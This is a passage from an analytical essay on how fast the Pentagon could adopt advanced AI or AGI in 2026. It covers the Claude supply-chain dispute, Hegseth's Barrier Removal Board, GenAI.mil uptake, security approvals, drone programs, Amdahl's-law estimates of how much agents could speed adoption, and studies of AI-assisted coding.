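In a short crisis, a state may not need to compel or replace anyone. The Pentagon already had Claude running on its own networks. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate this version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier that cannot reach a model presumably cannot switch it off. But Anthropic still trains the model, so it decides which requests the model tends to refuse, and the government depends on it for better versions. Anthropic also offered to help with the move to another system, so the case does not show how a state would manage if its supplier left without helping.

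Replacement worked because several companies had models of similar ability. That might not be true of the first AGI. If only one company had it, the state could not replace that company without giving up AGI, so it would have to accept the company's terms or try compulsion. Even with good substitutes, seven months could be a long delay, since at the 30-fold rate of progress in Davidson's calculation it would amount to about 18 years of ordinary progress.

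### Weeks, or nine years and then weeks

Maven supports two very different estimates of how quickly a military can adopt advanced AI. The optimistic one starts when a model is ready. The military needed no new aircraft or units to use Claude, and many users already knew the software around it. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon asks for new models within 30 days of release, which may be realistic when the new model updates one that is already connected.

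The pessimistic estimate includes everything that Claude depended on, such as the data links, the security approvals and the tens of thousands of people who used Maven. By this estimate, adoption took nine years, and only the last step was quick.

The pessimistic estimate is closer to the truth, but both are off. "Weeks" is too short for a model from a new supplier, since Claude took 15 months to go from announcement to wartime use and replacing it took several more months. Nine years is too long, because for much of that time there was no language model worth adding, and some of the remaining time was spent on changes of contractor and office. A fairer figure for the groundwork is about five years, from the first Scarlet Dragon exercise to the war.

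A state that got AGI tomorrow could therefore put it to work fairly soon in a headquarters that already had something like Maven, but elsewhere it would have to do the groundwork first. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven was spreading to areas such as logistics and budgeting. Maven had helped the military fire weapons faster than the Pentagon could easily keep track of them, and Stanley said the war had shown a need for a clearer view of the department's munitions stocks.

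Access to data and tools can matter as much as the model. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The Pentagon's general AI platform had frontier models too, but the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. An AGI with the same restrictions would be a very capable adviser, but someone would have to enter its information by hand.

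## The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove barriers to AI

An official who cannot connect an AI model to an inbox is usually blocked by a rule. In January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to start removing such rules. He had authority over the people who enforced them, but there was no invasion to scare them into cooperating, so the results are a fair test of whether leaders can end the adoption lag by order without a major war. The Iran war makes the test slightly less clear, though it was nothing like the total war in which Steckler expects most barriers to shrink.

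### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum dated January 9. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, wanted an "AI-first" force and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

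The order's main instrument was a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials for a quick decision. Hegseth's targets included data sharing, authorities to operate, testing, contracting and hiring. In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

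Because the board can waive only non-statutory rules, it can drop a security review that the Pentagon created but not the law that requires realistic field tests of weapons, which held up Fire Scout. It also cannot spend money that Congress provided for another purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point about the wider acquisition reforms, which officials must carry out within tight constraints set by Congress.

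Hegseth also told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with AI companies to have their newest models in use within 30 days of public release. A company's ability to meet this deadline became a main criterion for buying from it. The 30 days start at public release, so the rule would not apply to an AGI that a company kept private.

Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data now has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Hegseth also gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, which a May 2021 memorandum had already required.

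Some of his measures rely on incentives. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review, and the Pentagon will decide which AI systems to keep funding based mainly on how much people use them and what difference they make.

Finally, he named seven "pace-setting projects" meant to show how fast the department could move. Several involve AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

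| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
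| Project Grant | A more active form of deterrence, described only in general terms |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for all three million military and civilian personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who reports monthly to Michael and the deputy secretary. The projects had six months, until July 9, to give a first demonstration with their intended users.

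On June 5 the president backed the strategy in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", repeated the one-month target for new models and required the government to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their AI. It also listed assurance, which means checking that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, as one of four pillars, but it gave no office responsibility for this work and directed no money to it. It did order standard testing methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve corps of outside experts, all of which depend on funding from Congress.

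### A million and a half users

*Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Michael said in May that the number of people using AI tools had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. GenAI.mil alone had more than 1.3 million users, or over 40 percent of the department's personnel.

Hegseth's strategy deserves only limited credit for the spread of GenAI.mil. The platform opened with a government version of Google's Gemini in December 2025, a month before he created the board. It had 1.2 million users by about March, according to *گوگل عاملهای هوش مصنوعی به پنتاگون میدهد*, a summary of an Engadget report by the Iranian agency Mehr News.

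The number of users also overstates how many people used the tool regularly. The same summary reports 40 million prompts in roughly three months, or about 33 per user. Some people must have relied on the tool every day while many others tried it a few times. About 26,000 people, or 2 percent of users, had completed AI training, although later sessions were fully booked.

Most of the work was clerical. Google supplied ready-made agents that summarize meeting notes, draft budgets and check whether a proposal fits the national defense strategy. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that staff then built more than 100,000 agents of their own, which handled about 25,000 sessions a day on unclassified networks. The platform had 1.3 million people on it, so at most one in fifty would have used an agent on an average day.

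Force-wide access to a chatbot is a real achievement for a department that took years to replace a fitness test. It fits Horowitz's theory, because the tool cost little and nobody had to give up a job or a rank to introduce it. But full adoption requires a change in how the forces fight. Hegseth's own standard was closer to this, since he wrote that an AI-first force would redesign its work as if AI had existed when people first designed it. The number of accounts cannot show whether anyone has done so.

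### The July deadline

The projects closer to combat did less well. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not said where the projects stood.

On June 25, two weeks before the deadline, Pentagon officials announced a project called Agent Network, with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its agents are supposed to search intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes testing and operational evaluation as still to come.

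Six months was an ambitious target, so missing it would not be strong evidence that the order failed. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) praise an earlier program that linked data across military headquarters, because it had a minimum working version after 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. Radha Plumb used to run the Pentagon's AI office, which led that program, so she is not a neutral judge of it. If 18 months counts as quick, the pace-setting projects could miss the July target and still be fast.

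Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. Hegseth had also put six innovation offices under Michael and replaced three committees with a single Action Group to direct the offices. By June the group had published no results against measurable targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon's New Innovation System Deliver?* (2026).

The 30-day rule is similarly hard to check, but the dispute with Anthropic suggests the Pentagon was far from able to swap models at will. Hegseth's department had six months to remove Claude. On March 6, a week after the order, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior leaders they could apply to keep Anthropic's tools for longer where critical work had "no viable alternative". Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports that each application needed a comprehensive plan for reducing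 the risks. An order to move quickly had therefore added another application and approval process. Updating a model from a supplier already on the network should be easier than removing one, so the 30-day rule is most plausible for such updates.

### Permission to run software

Authority to operate is the approval that Hegseth's order most needed to speed up. Kane and Chaudhry write that an authorization can take 12 to 18 months. Reviewers examine one fixed version of the software, which made sense when software rarely changed. If an AI company released a new version every three months, a model approved after a 15-month review would be five versions out of date.

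Congress has written two remedies into law. Continuous authorization replaces the single review with constant monitoring, so a software update does not restart the process. Reciprocity means one part of the military accepts a security review another part has already done. Neither seems to have had much effect yet. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, nobody reported an authorization in under six months, and reciprocity often still meant repeating the whole review.

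The six-month finding is only weak evidence against the Barrier Removal Board, because the survey mostly measured the system Hegseth inherited. He created the board on January 9, so an application made the next day would have been only about six months old in the middle of the year. Another survey in 2027 would be a better measure of the board's effect.

The finding on reciprocity is harder to excuse, because Congress had told officials they could rely on a colleague's review and they repeated it anyway. The official who signs probably expects to be blamed if an intruder gets into the network, even if a colleague did the first review. Waiving the second review would not remove that fear. Someone would have to promise these officials that they would not be punished for trusting the first one.

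The Pentagon's own computing facilities also need accreditation, which takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. Hegseth wants new data centers on military land, and these would presumably have to go through the same process unless the board shortened it.

### Testers and empty desks

The Pentagon shortened testing by doing less of it. In May 2025, before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut roughly in half within a week. This office independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to AI models that do many jobs and change every few months.

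Each of those programs has one fewer office to satisfy, but may lose the time saved if operators later distrust the system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators refuse to use a system when nobody has worked out how it fails, much as the warship captain off Yemen sailed without his AI update. Independent testers also don't always slow deployment. The Predator drone went to war even though they judged it ineffective in 2001.

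The office for responsible AI, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, was in a similar state. It helps the rest of the Pentagon apply its guidelines on oversight, testing and monitoring. A GAO report of October 14 found that it had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to help offices solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

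GAO argues that responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Some reformers would see no harm in the staff vacancies, since fewer people would be writing guidelines. The evidence for GAO's view is suggestive but thin. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials wanted more help from people who knew the guidelines, but none of this evidence shows how much the vacancies delayed anyone's work.

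Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office restructured after its move into Michael's research and engineering organization. The Pentagon had made that move in August 2025 to speed up AI adoption, and promised that it would add no bureaucracy. Plumb and Horowitz predicted at the time that it would create new barriers, because the office would lose its direct place among the senior leadership and have to go through slower channels. The vacancies partly support their prediction, since the reorganization gave one of the offices involved a reason to stop hiring.

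### Replicator and 200,000 drones

Putting AI on laptops is an easier test of an order from the top than supplying drones, which people have to build and fly. The Pentagon had already tried once to get drones quickly by such an order, through Replicator, which delivered hundreds of systems instead of the promised thousands. The shortfall was largely due to the department's own procedures, so a board with the power to waive rules might well have helped.

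The newer Drone Dominance program has $1.1 billion to buy 200,000 small lethal drones by 2027, or about $5,500 each. Smith reports Michael as saying that only a handful of companies used to be authorized to sell drones to the department, and that "we kind of blew all that up". This is the best example of what a waiver can do, because a list of approved suppliers exists only on paper and an official can open it to newcomers in a day.

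The new suppliers still have to make the drones. The first 12 brigades to use Ukraine's online catalogue received over 19,000 drones a month. At that rate, the US order of 200,000 would last a force of the same size about ten months, though the types of drone may differ. Even if every delivery arrives on time, the United States will have bought enough to train with and to fight for a while. It would then need factories that could make drones as fast as its forces used them.

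It would also need units that know how to use them. On September 30 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would combine the military's scattered drone efforts. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers, such as buying equipment, that normally belong to the Army, the Navy and the other services. A command with these powers would not have to rely on the services' money and contracts, as Replicator did.

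A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the deadlines from a memo the team's leaders issued on November 30.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services how to set up careers in robotics |
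| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

If Rosen is right about promotion, the instruction on careers may matter more than the choice of commander. Robotics careers come first on the list, which is a good sign, but it will take far longer than a year to see whether those careers succeed.

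Congress could block a new combatant command, which needs its approval. The team's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass a law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That would let the command start early, but it might still need other offices' approval, as Schriever's missile division did for its first sixteen months.

The project has also drawn its leader, Owen West, away from another reform. By early March he had taken over the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms. Within weeks he announced that he would narrow its priorities, according to The Cipher Brief. By early October he was on leave from that job to run Project Agincourt.

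### Whether more waivers would have helped

Officials blame the rules and the people who hide behind them. Hegseth said barriers to data, testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, the results are disappointing because the board has not gone far enough. It has no power over statutes or the budget, it had been working for only six months when the July deadline passed, and many of the people who run the old procedures are still in place. The opening of the drone market and Replicator's failure both support this view.

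Kane and Chaudhry accept that removing rules was necessary and long overdue. But they argue that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem", and they name shortages in workforce, computing power, data, evaluation and authority to operate. Even if the board waived every hiring rule, a new engineer would still wait most of a year for a security clearance. The department often cannot train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts left the rights with the supplier and officials cannot waive those rights.

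The Pentagon does not know how many AI workers it lacks. According to DefenseScoop, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found earlier that the department could not fully identify who belongs to its AI workforce or which jobs need AI skills.

Two of the shortages Kane and Chaudhry list are partly the result of rules. Authority to operate is a procedure, and clearances take as long as they do partly because of how the government chooses to investigate people. Kane and Chaudhry want provisional security approvals to become normal for AI models that change often. They would keep a separate check on whether the model does what its maker claims, and would not relax it for anyone. This separation is sensible because a security approval only concerns the danger to the network, and a model could pass it in a week and still mistake a school for a barracks.

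The evidence fits their account better overall. The Pentagon moved quickly where a rule was holding up a finished product, as with GenAI.mil and the drone suppliers, and slowly where somebody had to evaluate a system, trust a colleague's review or build something new.

But the shortages were less a matter of bad luck than the word "capacity" suggests. The seven empty posts GAO reported had been authorized, and Hegseth had directed the whole department to use its special powers on hiring and pay. Michael said the Pentagon had already taken on several hundred recent graduates and expected to hire hundreds more by the end of the year. The Pentagon could evidently recruit when it wanted to, but its leaders chose to halve the testing staff and left the responsible AI posts unfilled. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across the department and a committee to settle who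 is accountable for it. By August the Pentagon had set up none of them, although all three deadlines had passed.

A budget and a recruiting drive can bring in engineers within a year or two, but waiving rules cannot. Kane and Chaudhry therefore propose making capacity a separate pace-setting project, with one leader, control over its budget and two years to show results. The project would be measured by engineers cleared and computing power delivered, which are harder to inflate than user accounts. Two years would be too long for a state that discovered it had AGI in the middle of a crisis.

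### Why the reforms may fade

Even the changes that worked could be temporary. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026), Mackenzie Eaglen argues that the Pentagon's bureaucracy has resisted sustained change because its incentives favor carrying on as before over experimenting. She calls the current reform agenda massive but expects no lasting results from it without sustained support and structural changes.

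In *The US military must move beyond defense reform theater*, Eaglen (2023) asked Congress to reform the department by removing laws and rules, because adding more would slow down "an already glacial organization". But she objects to a burst of activity because people who dislike it can wait for it to end.

Officials who oppose the waivers can easily wait for them to end. Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board by memorandum, and his successor could abolish it the same way. A Defense One article (2025) argued that bureaucracies move when a president puts political capital into an issue and lose momentum when his attention drifts. The president has helped so far with his June memorandum. But in September, three Democratic senators wrote that they were increasingly worried about agencies putting AI adoption ahead of AI governance, and a future Congress or president might share their priorities.

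The acquisition reforms also depended on money. War on the Rocks (2025) warned that they could fail entirely if the Pentagon did not request and justify the funds properly, or if the members of Congress who control spending did not support the reforms. The most important budget was for the year beginning in October 2026, the first full-year budget the administration had written. When that year began, Congress had passed only the stopgap law, which barred most new projects.

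None of this would matter for some purposes, such as a small cyber unit's use of an AGI under a single waiver, which it would need for only a few weeks and could finish using before officials lost interest. But changing a whole force takes longer than most defense secretaries serve. If the Autonomous Warfare Command meets its deadline of October 2027, it will have less than sixteen months to establish itself before the next president takes office. It would be more likely to survive if its powers were set in law than if they were only delegated by Hegseth.

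## AI agents doing the integration work

When the Pentagon waives a rule, a lot of work remains. Engineers have to connect the new system to old networks, contracting officers have to agree on terms, and instructors have to write manuals. In the cases so far, from the torpedo to Maven, people did nearly all of this work. If AI agents could do most of it, adoption might go much faster without any change in the rules.

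No earlier technology could do so much of the work of its own adoption, so we cannot judge from military history how well AI agents would do it, though we can calculate how much time there is to save. Most of the early evidence comes from software development, where agents already do a large share of the work.

### The steps an agent could take over

Much of adoption is work that a skilled person could do at a computer. The rest requires someone's authorization, live testing, production or human practice. Most steps involve both kinds of work.

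| Step | What an agent could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn reports from units into a draft | Commanders who agree on what they lack |
| Contracts | Draft terms and compare bids | Money from Congress and an official's signature |
| Code | Write and check links to existing systems | Access to those systems |
| Security paperwork | Describe the software and gather evidence about it | An official willing to accept the risk |
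| Data cleaning | Match and correct records | Permission from the data's owners |
| Manuals and doctrine | Write drafts and keep them current | Officers who accept them and practice them |
| Live testing | Plan trials and analyze the results | Prototypes, targets and time on a range |
| Production | Design parts and schedule the work | Factories, materials and workers |
| Training | Tutor each person | Flying hours and exercises with a whole unit |

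AI agents might speed up only part of security approval. An authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, presumably spent partly on writing documents and partly on waiting for an official to read them. An agent might write the documents in a day. But if every program used an agent, more applications would reach the same officials sooner, and the wait could get longer.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical program takes 96 months, half of it cognitive work, and its steps are done one after another. If AI does the cognitive half 20 times as fast, those 48 months shrink to 2.4. The other 48 months don't change, so the whole program takes about 50 months and finishes less than twice as fast.

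In general, if *p* is the share of the time that goes into cognitive work and *s* is how many times faster AI does it, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. Here it gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.025), or 1.9. Even an infinitely fast AI would only raise the speedup to 2, so the share of cognitive work soon matters more than the AI's speed. At the same 20-fold speed, the program would take 23 months if cognitive work made up 80 percent of it, and a little over nine months if it made up 95 percent.

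Davidson wants to automate procurement, which would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Keeping up with a 30-fold acceleration in technology would mean cutting a three-year delay to about five weeks. No matter how capable the AI is, that is possible only if the steps it cannot speed up take no more than five weeks in total.

AI might also shorten parts of the other 48 months. Suppose they consist of 18 months of live testing, 12 of production, 12 of training and 6 of waiting for approvals. The changes in the table are cumulative.

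| What changes | Total months | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 1 |
| AI does the cognitive work 20 times as fast | 50.4 | 1.9 |
| Simulation replaces two-thirds of live testing | 38.4 | 2.5 |
| The system mostly operates itself, which cuts training by three-quarters | 29.4 | 3.3 |
| The program needs no new hardware | 17.4 | 5.5 |
| Officials give approvals in one month instead of six | 12.4 | 7.7 |

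A software program whose leaders are in a hurry could therefore take about one year instead of eight. Live testing would take up almost half of that year, so the total depends heavily on how much of the testing simulation can replace.

Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, doubts that AI agents can get very far with the integration work. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he accepts that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. But he expects laboratories, test ranges, factories and field data to become the scarce resources once intelligence is plentiful. An AGI could propose a new material, for example, but someone would have to make it and measure how it behaves. The Mark 14 torpedo illustrates his point, because a simulation built on Newport's depth records would have reproduced their error.

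Lavelle therefore wants the military to build factories that can switch quickly between designs, and to link every platform to satellites that can send its data home in seconds. He thinks parts of the force without these links would not benefit directly from AGI. These preparations are sensible but take years, so a state that began them only after getting AGI would still face much of the delay.

The saving on training is also uncertain. A drone that flies itself needs no pilot, but it still needs mechanics, and commanders have to learn when to rely on it. Some of the work moves from training people to testing the machine.

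The formula is too simple in other ways. The Atlas and MRAP programs ran many steps at the same time, and AI saves no time by speeding up a step that nobody was waiting for. But programs also repeat steps, so an AI that caught a design fault before the first test could save a round of redesign and retesting, which the formula doesn't count.

### Two projects with the obstacles already cleared

*The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes an Army pilot that gave a few hundred soldiers and civilians AI agents that could work with data and tools. Jacob Green used them to build a database that other agents could consult, containing about 60,000 pages of laws, policies and regulations on military acquisition. If the database works well, it is the kind of tool an agent would need to draft contracts.

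He did this over two weekends, with less than 20 hours of his own attention and about $1,700 in AI costs. Using a standard cost model, he estimates that a team of four would have needed 12 to 13 months and cost the government between $840,000 and $1.2 million. On these figures, the labor fell by a factor of at least 300.

The true factor could be much smaller, because no team of four tried the work. The cost model relies largely on the number of lines of code, so it assumes that people would have needed to write all 9,500. This is also one participant's account of his own success, so it doesn't show how the other few hundred did.

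More importantly, the Army had already given him an accredited place to build software, and he was working with legal texts, so nothing had to be connected to a weapon. Nearly all of his project was cognitive work, for which the formula predicts the largest gains. The pilot is good evidence that a soldier can now build useful software very quickly once the permissions are in place, but it doesn't show how quickly the Army can grant them.

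Green also had the agents document everything in plain English, and a teammate who had not worked on the project took it over. Being able to hand over a project could matter as much as the speed, because when Ukraine's armed forces reassigned the programmers behind the systems linked to Delta, their projects stopped.

A larger example comes from a private firm. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, which would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

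Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. About two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with each other's work, and he had to change their instructions.

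Sumner could trust the result largely because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million automatic checks. The suite was written in a different language from either version of Bun, so it could check the new version the same way it had checked the old one. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. But 19 known faults still got through and had to be fixed later. One came from an instruction that ran in the developers' test version but disappeared from the finished product.

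The first stable version, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20 (Bun, 2026), 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the new code. If the work is counted up to that release, the translation took only a tenth of the time. But the release also contained many new features, and Anthropic had been using the port in one of its products since June, so the 14 weeks overstate the delay in putting the new code to use.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and he used a model that was not yet public. His account is still strong evidence about modernizing old software, which armed forces often have to do. The Pentagon could hope for similar speed on systems that have a complete set of automatic tests. Without tests, somebody would first have to find out what the old system is supposed to do, perhaps by asking people who have since retired.

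### More code, modestly more software

Single projects show what is possible when one capable person is in charge, but whole organizations have gained less. The best study of a single organization is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave staff twelve months to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study compares the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

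The company reached its target in the tenth month, as active developers went from about 21 proposed changes a month to 44. But output hardly changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing with practice. After adjusting for monthly changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the gain at roughly 1.5 times.

The same pattern may hold for GenAI.mil, which many Pentagon staff have so far used only lightly. If so, much of the benefit would come only after months of regular use.

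The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the military's integration work involves old systems, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. But the newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Bun's port also suggests that a military could sometimes translate the old code first.

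The company's reviewers could not keep up. Each had about twice as many changes to check, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on about 21 percent of changes, down from about 39 percent, and still approved about half of all changes without comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organizations, where human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Changes made with AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, although this gap disappeared when contributors were weighted differently.

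Developers at the company did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, would not show up in that measure. He and his colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for other firms, because the company was enthusiastic and put no limit on spending. They also could not assign AI to developers at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

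The number of code changes is weak evidence of whether anyone receives better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

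| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed at the next stage.

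A simple version shows how severe this is. Call the incoming code *x* and the human effort at the next stage *h*, start both at 1, and give them equal weight, which is an assumption made for this example. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is

(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 percent. If programmers who no longer had to write code helped review it, *h* would rise too and the gain would be larger.

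Demirer and colleagues had limited information about private code and did not cover software that organizations write for internal use, which is most of what a military would want from its agents. Many GitHub projects are also hobbies whose owners may not care about releasing anything. So the 30 percent figure may not apply to an army with an urgent need. The general pattern probably does, because more people must agree before code goes into use in a military than in most software firms.

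Both studies measured tools far less capable than AGI. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, so the newer tools eased the constraint, although much less than they increased the amount of code. An AGI that could reliably review, test and release software would ease it further, if people allowed it to do that work.

### Secrets and old records

Before an agent can connect two military systems, somebody has to know how secret the data is. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of automated classification within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The Air Force's top civilian leads the pilot, which uses software from that service.

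Hundreds of officials now decide what to classify, using old programs and methods that produce many errors and too much secrecy. The paper backlog is about 140 million pages. One person reading a page a minute would need almost 1,200 working years to finish it. An AI could read it far sooner, once somebody had scanned the pages.

If the trial succeeds, Feinberg wants the system to become the single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. This could mean that the system records decisions officials still make, or that it makes the decisions itself. Only the second would eliminate the wait for an official, but it would also leave no official accountable for a mistake.

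Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help, since most information is not very sensitive. But an AI could mislabel documents faster than people do, and an enemy could piece together a secret from several individually harmless releases. He questioned how short the trial seemed. The trial is still only a plan, so it shows only that the Pentagon is willing to try automating a step that requires both judgment and authority.

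The Pentagon's accountants have gone further in working around old systems. After eight failed attempts at a clean audit of the whole department, they want one by 2028. Jules Hurst, the chief financial officer, says that modernizing all the systems in two years "is not feasible" (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). Instead, his staff copy data from 70 critical systems into one platform, where software, including AI, can match transactions and find errors.

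The approach seems to be working, since auditors have for the first time given clean opinions on most of the department's assets, about 56 percent. But integrating the platform isn't instant, and the government has hired a company to do it under a five-year order worth more than $821 million. The old systems also stay in use, and Hurst has put off fixing many of their weaknesses.

### Redesigning the organization

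Someone who expects AGI to remove the adoption lag could object that the worked example only has an AI fill in the same forms faster, when an AGI might find most of the forms unnecessary. It could replace 70 accounting systems with one, design equipment that needs no new crews, or, as in *AI 2027*, plan a new force that shares few procedures with the old one. The formula treats the steps as fixed, so it leaves out the gain from removing them.

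Some of the evidence supports this. The software company doubled its output by sending work around its reviewers, not by making them faster. In work that He and colleagues summarize, economists found that firms' computer purchases from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when the firms also reorganized work, taught new skills and decentralized decisions. If the largest gains come from reorganizing, a calculation that assumes the organization stays the same will be too pessimistic.

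But the same research found that the gains came late, because firms had to reorganize as well as adopt computers. An AGI could find a better way to organize faster, but it would still have to get people to adopt it, including some who would lose their jobs or rank.

People in defense usually reply that somebody must grant the AI access and answer for its errors. The company's managers could bypass their own reviewers because they controlled the review process, but a defense secretary controls only part of the process he would want to bypass, since Congress controls the money and the statutes. Congress might refuse to repeal the laws in the way even if an AGI identified exactly which ones to repeal.

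Responsibility is also hard to automate. The Cipher Brief points out that "the algorithm made a choice" would probably not be a strong legal defense for a commander after an accident. A commander who expects blame has good reason to check the AI's work or keep it off important tasks. Better records of why the AI acted would help investigators, but the commander still would not know in advance whether to trust it.

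The US government has begun to treat this as a question of command. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that the weapons "respect the chain of command". An article in War on the Rocks argues that only something with discretion can respect a rule, so an agent is more like a subordinate than a tool. It notes that the Army classifies its mine-detector dogs as specialized tools but still assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

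The argument for redesign is strong on how much time AGI could eventually save, but weaker on how soon. Redesign would replace a lot of work with a few large decisions about who gives up power, which can be harder to make than small ones. A leader in a crisis might make them anyway. This would be easiest in a new organization with no existing staff to persuade, like Schriever's missile division, though even that division got its full powers only after sixteen months.

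### Trust as a delay

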